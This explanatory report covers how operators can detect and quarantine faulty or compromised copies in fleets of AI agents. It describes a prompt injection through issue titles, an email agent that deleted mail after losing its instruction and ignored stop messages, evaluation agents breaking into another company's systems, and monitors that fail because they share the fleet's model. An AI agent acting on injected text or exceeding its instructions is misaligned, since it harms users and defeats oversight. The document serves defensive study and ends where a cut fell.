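# Detecting and quarantining degraded or compromised instances among many copies of one AI agent

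## How one copy of an AI agent can go wrong while the others do not

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. Companies usually run more than one agent. A coding service may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and an agent may start more copies to divide up a job. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about responsibility for what agents do, cites Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task.

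One copy of an AI agent can lose track of its work, or start following a stranger's instructions, while the others carry on normally. The operator then has to find the bad copy among many that look just like it and stop it before it does damage. Sometimes the fault is in the model that all the copies share, and stopping one copy does not fix it.

The *weights* are the learned numbers that define a model. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context, memory, tools and credentials. Its *context* is the text it takes as input: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. A *fleet* is all the instances of one model that an operator runs at the same time.

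### What the copies share and what they do not

Every instance in a fleet has the same weights and usually the same system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places at the start of each context.

In April 2024, when users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, the company's Jason Clinton replied that the model was stored in one unchanging file, which tens of thousands of identical servers loaded and ran with the same software. He wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the reply on his blog.

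That may well have been right about the weights, but it does not mean that every user always gets the same quality. Sixteen months later, in August and early September 2025, users again reported poor answers. This time the cause was three separate bugs in the infrastructure around the model, which Anthropic serves on three different hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic also took time to establish which models were affected. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it added another model to the list ten minutes before it announced that it had found the root causes.

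So a good deal can differ from one instance to the next:

- Context. Two instances may start from the same prompt, but the first message from a user already separates them.
- Memory. Many agents save notes or files and read them again in later sessions.
- Tools and credentials. One instance can only read files, while another holds a key that lets it publish software.
- Serving hardware and the software on it, as in the 2025 case.
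- Random sampling. A model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the serving software draws one. Two instances with the same context can therefore write different things, and because each reads its own output back, a small early difference may grow.

Many instances also run only briefly, on one subtask, with no information about the larger job, as *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out. This makes it hard for them to recognise that something is wrong with their own instructions.

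*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophy paper about which part of an AI system could count as a mind, separates the *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model, from the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on a single conversation. Large services spread one conversation over many machines, so one step may run in New York and the next in Texas. A single chip also processes several conversations in parallel. Switching off a server may therefore fail to stop a misbehaving agent, and it will interrupt the work of unrelated users. Instead, the operator needs to stop the virtual instance, along with its memory, tools and credentials. However, some services pass a conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through, so what looks like one agent in the operator's records may have run on two sets of weights.

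Where a fault is located also affects how long it lasts. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by timescale. Some act within one model call, some within one session, and others persist across sessions in stored memory or somewhere deeper, such as the weights. The same sorting seems to work for accidents. Starting a fresh instance clears faults that were only in the old context, but it doesn't clear a bad entry in a memory store that the new instance will read, and it doesn't change the weights.

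### Degraded, compromised and drifted instances

A *degraded* instance is one whose output has worsened because of a technical fault, with no attacker involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had such a fault in spring 2026. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, and this reasoning normally stays in the context for later steps to use. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers wanted to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so they planned to clear the old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. The instance gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Sessions that were never idle for an hour did not trigger the bug. Anthropic shipped the change on March 26 and fixed the bug on April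 10.

A *compromised* instance follows an outsider's instructions. The outsider may have talked the model out of its rules (a *jailbreak*) or planted text in its stored memory. Another route is *prompt injection*, in which the agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads for its work. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, set up a process that started a Claude instance for every issue (a bug report or a request) that anyone filed on the project's GitHub page. The process copied the issue's title into the prompt, which left an opening for prompt injection. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, showed that instructions in a title could get the instance to run an outsider's code. This worked in every attempt on a test copy of the project. An instance handling an ordinary bug report a minute later would have had the same weights and prompt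 template, but no injected instructions to follow.

A *drifted* instance has moved away from its task or its rules while working, without anyone pushing it to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to go through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until told. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and its size triggered *compaction*, a step in which the software shortens older text to make room. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Without the instruction to wait, the agent began deleting mail in bulk.

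One could argue that Yue's agent was degraded, since a technical step removed the instruction, so the categories are not sharply separated. The labels are still useful because the conditions look different from outside. A degraded instance does its work badly, so a quality test has a fair chance of catching it. But a compromised or drifted instance may work very well, as Yue's agent did when it deleted email efficiently. Recognizing the problem in such a case requires knowing what the task was and who had the right to change it.

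### When the fault is in every copy

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited how much the model wrote between tool calls and in its final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Until then, any session with the new prompt had the fault, whatever its user was doing.

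A fault can also be in the weights. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces much of this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of goblin mentions, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Anyone comparing instances at the time would have found the odd ones concentrated under one setting and might have blamed that setting alone.

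A fault in the weights or in a shared prompt makes every instance suspect, so there is no healthy majority to compare with, and a replacement instance will have the same fault. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which many copies fail at once from a shared cause. The operator needs a reference from outside the fleet, such as an older version of the model or prompt, a fixed set of tests, or a person who knows what good output looks like.

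A fault can affect many instances without affecting the whole fleet. Besides the idle-session bug and the length limit, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in early March. Each of these three changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. In the Cline case, a malicious title would hijack only the instance that read it, but the same title would probably have worked on any other instance.

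### What identical copies are good for, and what they cost

Because the instances have identical weights, an operator can compare them to learn what normal behaviour looks like. If ninety-nine instances handle some kind of request one way and the hundredth does something else, the difference has to come from context, memory, tools, serving hardware or chance, and the operator can check these one by one. Comparison has limits, since instances with different jobs ought to behave differently.

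Replacing an instance is also easy. An operator can start a new copy from the weights alone, from the weights and the system prompt, or from the whole conversation so far. Copying the conversation keeps the work already done, but it also copies any injected text that caused the problem.

Copies of one agent share the same weaknesses. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, gives scale as one reason for caution, because errors can compound or repeat across many conversations and become harder to correct. It describes the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". A thousand human employees are unlikely to all fall for the same trick on the same day because they differ from one another, but copies of one agent have none of that variety.

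Shared weights also undermine the most obvious safeguard, which is to ask several instances and take the majority answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that agreement can overstate the evidence when agents share models, context or sources. Five instances that agree may therefore provide no more evidence than one.

Instances also give each other work, and a bad one can do more harm when it directs others than when it takes direction. Under *Claude's Constitution*, a Claude instance that directs others acts as their operator or user, and it treats whatever they send back as information, not instructions. If instances follow this, a compromised director can give orders to all its subagents, while a compromised subagent can mislead its director but cannot give it orders.

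### Noticing, identifying, isolating, restoring

Catching a bad instance involves at least four separate jobs, and an operator can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, which can be hard. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

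The next problem is identifying which instance is responsible. Arbel and colleagues pose this question as "Which AI Did It?" and imagine a case set in 2030 in which a household's agents, from several companies, break into a neighbouring network. By the time anyone investigates, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the decisive step. The same problem could already arise in today's fleets, because a short-lived instance leaves behind only what somebody chose to log.

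To *quarantine* an instance is to cut it off from peers, tools, credentials and shared storage while keeping its state for study. Telling an instance to stop does not quarantine it, because the message is just more text in the model's context. Yue sent several messages from a phone ordering the agent to stop, but it kept deleting, and Yue had to run to the computer. Quarantine therefore has to act on the software and permissions around the model. For prevention, it must also take effect before the harm becomes irreversible, as Yang and colleagues note of interventions.

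Restoring service can take more than removing a bad instance, because its effects can outlast it. When adnanthekhan published the Cline weakness on February 9, 2026, Cline removed the issue-handling process the same day and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong publishing token. There was no longer an instance to quarantine, but the exposed token still worked, and on February 17 someone used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It remains unclear whether that person had got in through the Claude instance, though adnanthekhan considers it the most obvious path.

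### Detection rates, false alarms and kinds of evidence

Two numbers describe how well a detector picks out bad instances. The *detection rate* is the share of bad instances that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good instances that it flags. Neither is enough on its own, since a detector that flags every instance has a perfect detection rate.

How useful the flags are depends on a further number, the share of the fleet that is bad to begin with. If that share is *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*, then the proportion of flagged instances that really are bad is

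*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 10 instances in a fleet of 10,000 are bad. A detector that catches 90 percent of bad instances and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones would flag 9 bad instances and about 100 good ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. An operator who quarantined every flagged instance would stop about eleven healthy instances for each bad one. That might be acceptable if each instance stood to lose a minute of work, but it would be hard to accept if each stood to lose a day's work.

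Several kinds of evidence bear on how well detection and quarantine work. Proofs from fault-tolerant computing establish what is possible under stated assumptions, such as how many copies are faulty, but copies of one model may not meet those assumptions. Researchers can use epidemic models to calculate how fast quarantine must be for a given rate of spread, but they have to supply that rate. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the bad agent themselves, so they can calculate detection and false-alarm rates for their setup, which usually has few agents and a fault they chose. Measurements of live services detect faults that nobody planted, so the number missed is unknown. A case report, such as the one on the OpenAI evaluation agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, can trace a failure step by step but covers only one case. Operators' own guidance records what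 people do about bad instances, but much less often whether it helped.

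## Theory: outvoting faulty copies and working out which they are

A common way to get reliable results from unreliable computers is to run several copies of a computation and compare the answers. If two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the Airbus A310, on which two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the aircraft could still fly and land safely using backup procedures.

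With three copies, two good ones can outvote a bad one, and with five, three can outvote two. In general, a vote among *n* copies gives the right answer despite *f* faulty ones if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, because the good copies then outnumber the bad.

That figure is for a plain vote, in which every copy answers the same question and sends its answer to a trusted counter. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the good copies also need to start from the same input. This is hard to guarantee, because two processors that read a clock just as it advances may get different times without either being faulty. With AI agents, two healthy instances given the same task can also write different programs that both work. A vote therefore suits questions with a short, definite answer, such as whether to approve a payment.

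If there is no trusted counter, the copies have to reach a decision by sending each other messages. A faulty copy can then send different messages to different peers, so 2*f* + 1 copies may no longer be enough.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease put the problem as a story. Several generals are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the other generals, here called lieutenants. A solution is a procedure for exchanging messages that meets two conditions:

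- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The story gave its name to the *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may do anything, including sending conflicting information to different peers.

Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant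 1 reports. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition.

The result for larger groups follows from this one. If a procedure let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *f* generals. A single traitor among the three would control only *f* of the parts, so the three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

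Four generals, including the commander, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what they received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values they hold. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still holds the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants honestly pass on what they received, so all three hold the same set of values and reach the same decision, even if the commander sent each of them a different value. They retreat if there is no majority. Each further traitor requires another round of passing messages on. Under this procedure, four generals send 9 messages to settle one order, while seven generals, who can cope with two traitors, send 156.

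Signatures make the problem easier if nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed message and anyone can check a signature. A lieutenant then can't invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find out by forwarding the signed copies to each other, and they choose between the orders by a rule fixed in advance. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traitors.

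Lamport's note on an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), gives a different figure, 2*f* + 1 with signatures. The two results are consistent because they concern slightly different goals. Signatures can get every loyal member to hold the same set of reports, however many traitors there are, but picking the right answer from those reports by majority still requires more good reporters than bad ones.

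In an AI fleet, the software around each instance could sign that instance's messages. This would stop a compromised instance from impersonating another or altering an order it passes on. The signature would not show that a message's contents are sound, since an instance that has obeyed injected text can send the result under its own valid signature.

These limits describe the worst that traitors could do, and real faults may be milder. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents often coped when more than a third of their members were faulty. However, the faulty members were weaker models, and each task had only ten selected questions.

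### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, turned the theory into a working method for running one service, such as a file store, on several machines called replicas. Their method also needs 3*f* + 1 replicas. With four replicas, one of which may be faulty, the service can't wait for all four to confirm that they have saved a file, because the faulty one may never answer, so it goes ahead after three. When someone later reads the file, the service again waits for only three answers. The two groups of three share at least two replicas, and at most one of those is faulty, so at least one good replica in the second group has the right version. With only three replicas in total, the service could wait for only two each time, and the only replica the two groups share could be the faulty one.

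In normal operation, a client sends a request to the replicas, and one of them, the primary, gives the request a number. The others exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that enough of them have accepted the same number for the same request, so that all good replicas carry out requests in the same order. Each replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of these must be good. If the primary stalls, the others time out and switch to a new one. A file system that Castro and Liskov built this way ran between 2 percent faster and 24 percent slower than standard systems without replication.

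The guarantee holds only while fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty, and an attacker might take over more than that one at a time over the years. A replica under an attacker's control may also behave correctly until the attacker controls enough others. Castro and Liskov therefore restart every replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects it. A timer that an attacker can't change without physical access hands control to a small program in read-only memory, which saves the replica's data and reboots the machine with code known to be correct. The replica then changes its keys, so that an attacker who stole the old ones can't impersonate it, and checks its data against the others'. With this *proactive recovery*, the guarantee holds as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within any one short window, which can be a few minutes long.

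An operator can restart AI instances on a schedule for the same reason. Good replicas all hold the same data, so a restarted replica can repair its copy from the others, but a restarted AI instance usually can't, because there is no other copy of its context and memory.

Castro and Liskov also note that their method does not protect secrets, since a faulty replica may leak whatever it holds. This is important for agents because voting protects only the decisions that are put to a vote, and an instance holding a key that lets it publish software can use the key without one.

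### Working out which unit is faulty

Voting can give the right answer without identifying which copy was wrong. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) describes fault tolerance as masking a limited number of failures. The faulty copies stay in the system, and each one reduces the number of further faults the system can mask.

The copies can also check one another, but a faulty copy may give wrong results when it checks others. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) works out when such checks are still enough to identify the faulty units. In its model, now known as system-level diagnosis, each unit tests some of the others and reports each as healthy or faulty. Healthy units always report correctly, but a faulty unit may report either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests.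 Somebody then collects the reports and tries to identify every faulty unit, knowing only that there are at most *t* of them.

This can work only if there are at least 2*t* + 1 units. With 2*t* units, half might be faulty, and each half might vouch for its own members and accuse the other half. The reports would look the same if the two halves were swapped, so nobody could tell which half was faulty.

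At least *t* others must also test each unit. With fewer testers, a unit and all its testers could be faulty without exceeding the limit of *t*, so no report on that unit could be trusted.

Take five units, A to E, of which at most two are faulty. Each tests the next two in a circle, so D tests E and A, and E tests A and B. Suppose that A and B are faulty and give the most damaging reports they can:

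| Tester | Reports on the next two units |
|---|---|
| A (faulty) | B healthy, C faulty |
| B (faulty) | C faulty, D faulty |
| C | D healthy, E healthy |
| D | E healthy, A faulty |
| E | A faulty, B faulty |

Counting accusations gives a bad result here because C is healthy but has two accusers, as many as A and more than B. Reasoning from the limit on the number of faults works better. C and D both report that E is healthy. If E were faulty, both reports would be false, so C and D would be faulty too, and three faulty copies would exceed the limit. E must therefore be healthy, and its reports on A and B must be true.

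If the two faulty units are not neighbours, say A and C, then B reports D healthy, D reports E healthy, and E reports B healthy. If any one of these three were faulty, the unit that reported it healthy would also be faulty, and so on around the loop, which again makes three faulty units. So all three are healthy, B's report identifies C as faulty, and D's report identifies A as faulty. Any other pair of faulty units in the circle is a rotation of one of these two cases.

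With fewer tests, the method can't always identify every faulty unit. Suppose each unit tests only the next one, E reports that A is faulty, A reports that B is faulty, and the other three reports are favourable. A must be faulty, since otherwise E, D and C would all have given false reports. But that makes A's report on B unreliable, so B may or may not be faulty. Preparata and colleagues define a separate, easier task, which is to find at least one faulty unit, replace it and test again.

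The two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, as in the circle above. Suppose instead that D and E test each other and are otherwise tested only by C. Each has two testers, as the rule for two faults requires. But if C is faulty and D and E accuse each other, no healthy third unit has tested either one, so nobody can tell which of them is the second faulty unit.

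The method would be practical for a fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 instances with at most ten bad ones, identifying all the bad ones at once takes at least ten testers per instance, or 100,000 tests. If each instance tests only the next one in a single circle, 10,000 tests are enough to find at least one bad instance, and the operator can then repeat the round.

It's less clear that the assumptions hold. Healthy AI instances will sometimes be wrong when they review another instance's work. If they wrongly accuse 1 percent of the healthy instances they test, the 100,000 tests will produce about a thousand false accusations, while the operator is looking for only ten bad instances. Requiring six of an instance's ten testers to agree would remove nearly all of the false accusations if the testers made their mistakes independently. But testers with the same weights may well misread the same piece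 of work in the same way.

The number of faulty units can also exceed the limit *t*. Preparata and colleagues mention that if every report around a circle is favourable, either no unit is faulty or all of them are. A fault in the shared weights could produce the second case, in which every instance is faulty but reports the others as sound.

### Logs that show who did what

In system-level diagnosis, an accusation is a report that nobody can check on its own. *PeerReview* (2007), by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes a system in which an accuser must produce evidence that everyone else can verify.

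Every machine in the system keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each log entry has a *hash*, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. A machine signs its latest hash and includes it with every message or acknowledgment it sends. If it later rewrites its log, or keeps two versions to show to different machines, its log won't match all the signed hashes that other machines have kept.

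Each machine also has several *witnesses*, other machines that regularly fetch its log and check it. A witness runs a reference copy of the software on the inputs from the log and compares the outputs. If they differ, the log and the signed statement together prove that the machine departed from its software. Anyone can repeat the check, so a faulty witness can't get a healthy machine declared faulty. A machine that doesn't answer is only suspected, and it can clear itself by answering.

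The guarantee requires at least one honest party among each machine and its witnesses. Few witnesses are needed if the operator accepts a small risk that some machine has only faulty ones. *PeerReview* gives a formula for this risk. In a system of 10,000 machines of which 0.1 percent are faulty, three witnesses per machine keep the risk to about 1 in 100,000. If 10 percent are faulty, each machine needs nine witnesses for the same risk. The formula assumes that faults are independent, so it does not cover a fault that affects every machine, including the witnesses.

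Haeberlen and colleagues note that the method detects a fault only after the fault has affected a healthy machine, so it is not sufficient by itself where the damage is irreversible, as when someone deletes every copy of a file. They also note that it can't check reports about the outside world. For example, a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale will still have a consistent log.

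The replay is the difficult part for AI agents because it works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and language models normally generate text partly at random. A witness would need a record of the random draws and a way to reproduce the model's arithmetic exactly.

Even a perfect replay would miss some of the most important cases. *PeerReview* counts a machine as faulty if it departs from its reference software. When the Claude instance in the Cline case obeyed the injected title, it was running the right weights on the text it had received, so a replay would produce the same action and reveal no fault. The same is true of Summer Yue's email agent after it lost the instruction to wait. Replay can reveal altered software, the wrong weights or a faulty chip, but somebody still has to judge whether the action was authorised.

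A log that nobody can alter without being detected is still useful for this. It records which text an instance had read before it acted, where the text came from and which other instances received it. Arbel and colleagues ask "Which AI Did It?", and these records would help considerably in answering that, even for instances that no longer exist.

### Do copies fail independently?

All of these methods assume a limit on how many copies are faulty at once. Whether a real system stays within the limit depends largely on whether one copy's failure makes another's more likely. Castro and Liskov say that replication has little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, because the chance of exceeding the limit is then not much smaller than the chance of a single fault. They write that their own method can't mask a software error that occurs in all copies at once.

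Engineers once hoped to avoid such errors by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

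Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 cases of shared failure, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reviews the experiment. A total as high as 1,255 is practically impossible if failures are independent.

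About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those they first analysed involved programmers from both universities. They did not think the specification was to blame. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake.

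In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, a third each in the languages Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 21 failed the acceptance test, and nobody gave the agents a chance to fix them. Shape of Code compares the two experiments by the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed:

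| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, about 70 times as often in Pascal and Rust. The counts are nearly the same in all three languages, so changing the language seems to have done little to vary the mistakes. Ron and colleagues still found that groups of programs were more reliable on average than single programs.

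This evidence about fleets is indirect because it covers only mistakes in programs that agents wrote, and a running agent can fail in many other ways. But those agents came from five different companies, and copies of a single model have more in common, so one would expect the copies' mistakes to overlap at least as much.

A small calculation shows how much this matters for a vote. Suppose five instances answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is

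10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 percent. Voting has cut the error rate to less than a tenth.

Now suppose that half of each instance's errors come from a cause that strikes all five at once, such as a misleading sentence that any copy of the model would misread. This happens on 5 percent of questions, and then the vote is always wrong. On the remaining 95 percent, each instance has to be wrong about 5.3 percent of the time to bring its total back to 10 percent. Three or more are then wrong together about 0.13 percent of the time. The overall error rate of the vote is

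0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 percent. Each instance is exactly as reliable as before, but the vote is wrong six times as often.

Adding voters would hardly help, because the rate can't fall below 5 percent even with a thousand of them. Knight and Leveson were more hopeful about larger groups, which was reasonable for their programs because a typical mistake affected a few of the 27 and the rest could outvote them. Faults in shared weights or a shared prompt affect all the copies that share them, so there is no sound majority to outvote the faulty ones.

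Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence, as Yang and colleagues warn. All five instances give the same wrong answer once in 100,000 questions if their errors are independent, but once in 20 with the shared cause. An operator who investigates only when instances disagree would miss nearly all the failures that matter here.

### Monitors that share the fleet's model

Many operators would like an AI model to monitor their agents by reading what each agent has done and raising an alert if something looks wrong. The model they already run is an obvious candidate. The same reasoning about shared causes applies here, because whatever makes an agent fail could also make a monitor running the same model miss the failure.

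Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of bad instances whose faults are unrelated to its own weaknesses. If half of the fleet's faults come from a weakness the monitor shares, and it misses all of those, it catches only 45 percent overall. Adding a second monitor on the same model would raise this only to 49.5 percent, even if it caught 90 percent of the unrelated faults the first one missed. An operator who had tested the monitor only on unrelated faults would believe it caught 90 percent of all bad instances.

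How much a monitor shares with the agent it watches depends on where the fault is. A monitor with the same weights has its own context, so it may be quite good at catching an agent that has drifted because it lost an instruction. It is less likely to catch a fault in the weights. If training has made a bad habit normal for a model, as it did with the goblins in OpenAI's models, a monitor built on that model may not flag it.

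Prompt injection is a mixed case. The injected text starts out only in the agent's context, but the monitor has to read what the agent read to judge the agent, which puts the text in the monitor's context too. A clear instruction to treat everything in the record as evidence may protect the monitor, but an attack that gets past one copy of a model is more likely than usual to get past another.

The natural solution is to make the monitor different from the copies it checks. Castro and Liskov recommend similar diversity among replicas, which can run different software in different places under different administrators. An AI monitor can differ mainly in its model, its prompt or the evidence it sees.

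Using a different model seems the most thorough change, because a fault in one company's weights may not exist in another's. But the coding experiment used agents from five vendors, and their programs still failed on the same inputs far too often. If part of that overlap comes from the difficulty of the problem itself, changing the model won't remove it. The other model may also be weaker and miss things a copy of the agent's own model would understand.

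Changing the monitor's prompt takes far fewer resources. It protects the monitor from faults in the agents' system prompt, such as Claude Code's length limit, but doesn't change the monitor's weights.

Giving the monitor different evidence may be the most useful of the three. Lamport and colleagues make a related point about missile defence. Several processors that all rely on one radar are no protection if the radar is wrong, so an important input needs several independent sources. A monitor could likewise work from records of which files an agent changed and which addresses it contacted, and never read the agent's own account, which then couldn't mislead it. But such a monitor has less information about what the agent was supposed to be doing. In the records alone, Yue's agent would have looked like any program clearing out an old inbox. To see the problem, the monitor would have needed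 the instruction to wait, which was in the conversation.

Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers deliberately look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. A fleet operator could similarly plant faults that are known to fool the agents and count how often the monitor misses them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of faults in general but only 30 percent of these misses many of the same faults as the agents, whichever company made it.

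## Theory: detection methods modelled on the immune system

Voting and mutual testing compare copies with one another. An operator can also record normal behaviour and treat anything else as suspect. The vertebrate immune system works partly this way, and computer scientists have used it as a model for security since the 1990s.

T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that bind to fragments of protein. The body builds these receptors partly at random, so some would bind to its own proteins and start an attack on healthy tissue. Young T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where most of those that react to the body's own proteins die. Immunologists call this process *negative selection*. The surviving T cells react to foreign proteins, including those of a virus the body has never encountered.

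### The negative selection algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, copied this process to detect changes in computer files, such as those that a virus makes. It was the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer, according to Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*. The protected data are called *self*, and the algorithm has five steps:

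1. Cut the data into strings of equal length.
2. Generate a random string of the same length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare the candidate with every self string. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* neighbouring positions. Discard the candidate if it matches any self string.
4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, keep comparing the data with the detectors. A match means that something has changed.

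In an example from the paper, the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The candidate 1000 fails because its last three digits agree with those of 0000. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any self string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changed 0011 to 0001, this detector would match the new string in the last two positions and reveal the change. It would miss a change from 0011 to 0010, so one detector is not enough.

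The number needed depends on *Pm*, the chance that a detector matches a random string, and *Pf*, the chance of missing a change that the operator will accept. One detector misses a random new string with probability 1 − *Pm*, so *N* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *Pm*)^*N*. When *Pm* is small, this is close to e^(−*N* × *Pm*), and setting it equal to *Pf* gives

*N* = −ln(*Pf*) / *Pm*.

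The operator has to generate more candidates than this, because many will match self. With *Ns* self strings, a candidate survives with probability (1 − *Pm*)^*Ns*, so the number of candidates needed is about

*N* / (1 − *Pm*)^*Ns*.

If the operator accepts a miss rate of 10 percent and each detector matches 2 percent of random strings, about 115 detectors are enough, however much data they protect. Finding them requires testing about 870 candidates if there are 100 self strings, but about 2.8 million if there are 500.

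Forrest and colleagues point out that the number of candidates is lowest when *Pm* is about 1/*Ns*. With 500 self strings, this means each detector matches only 0.2 percent of random strings. The operator then needs about 1,150 detectors but only about 3,100 candidates. Producing the detectors takes much less computation, but every later check of the data takes ten times as many comparisons.

In tests on random data, the formula predicted that 46 detectors would miss 9.4 percent of changes. They missed 8.5 percent with 8 self strings and 15.7 percent with 128, so the formula underestimated the miss rate for the larger set. A real virus was easier to catch because it added 300 bytes to the end of a file, which created many new strings. In one configuration, ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. But when a single instruction in a program changed, even 100 detectors missed the change 24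 percent of the time.

The method assumes that the data are sound when the operator makes the detectors. It also can't detect deletions, because removing a string doesn't create a new one for a detector to match. This would be a serious gap for AI agents. A detector that looked for foreign text in each instance's context would have missed the problem with Summer Yue's email agent, which failed because an instruction had disappeared.

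### Different detectors for each copy

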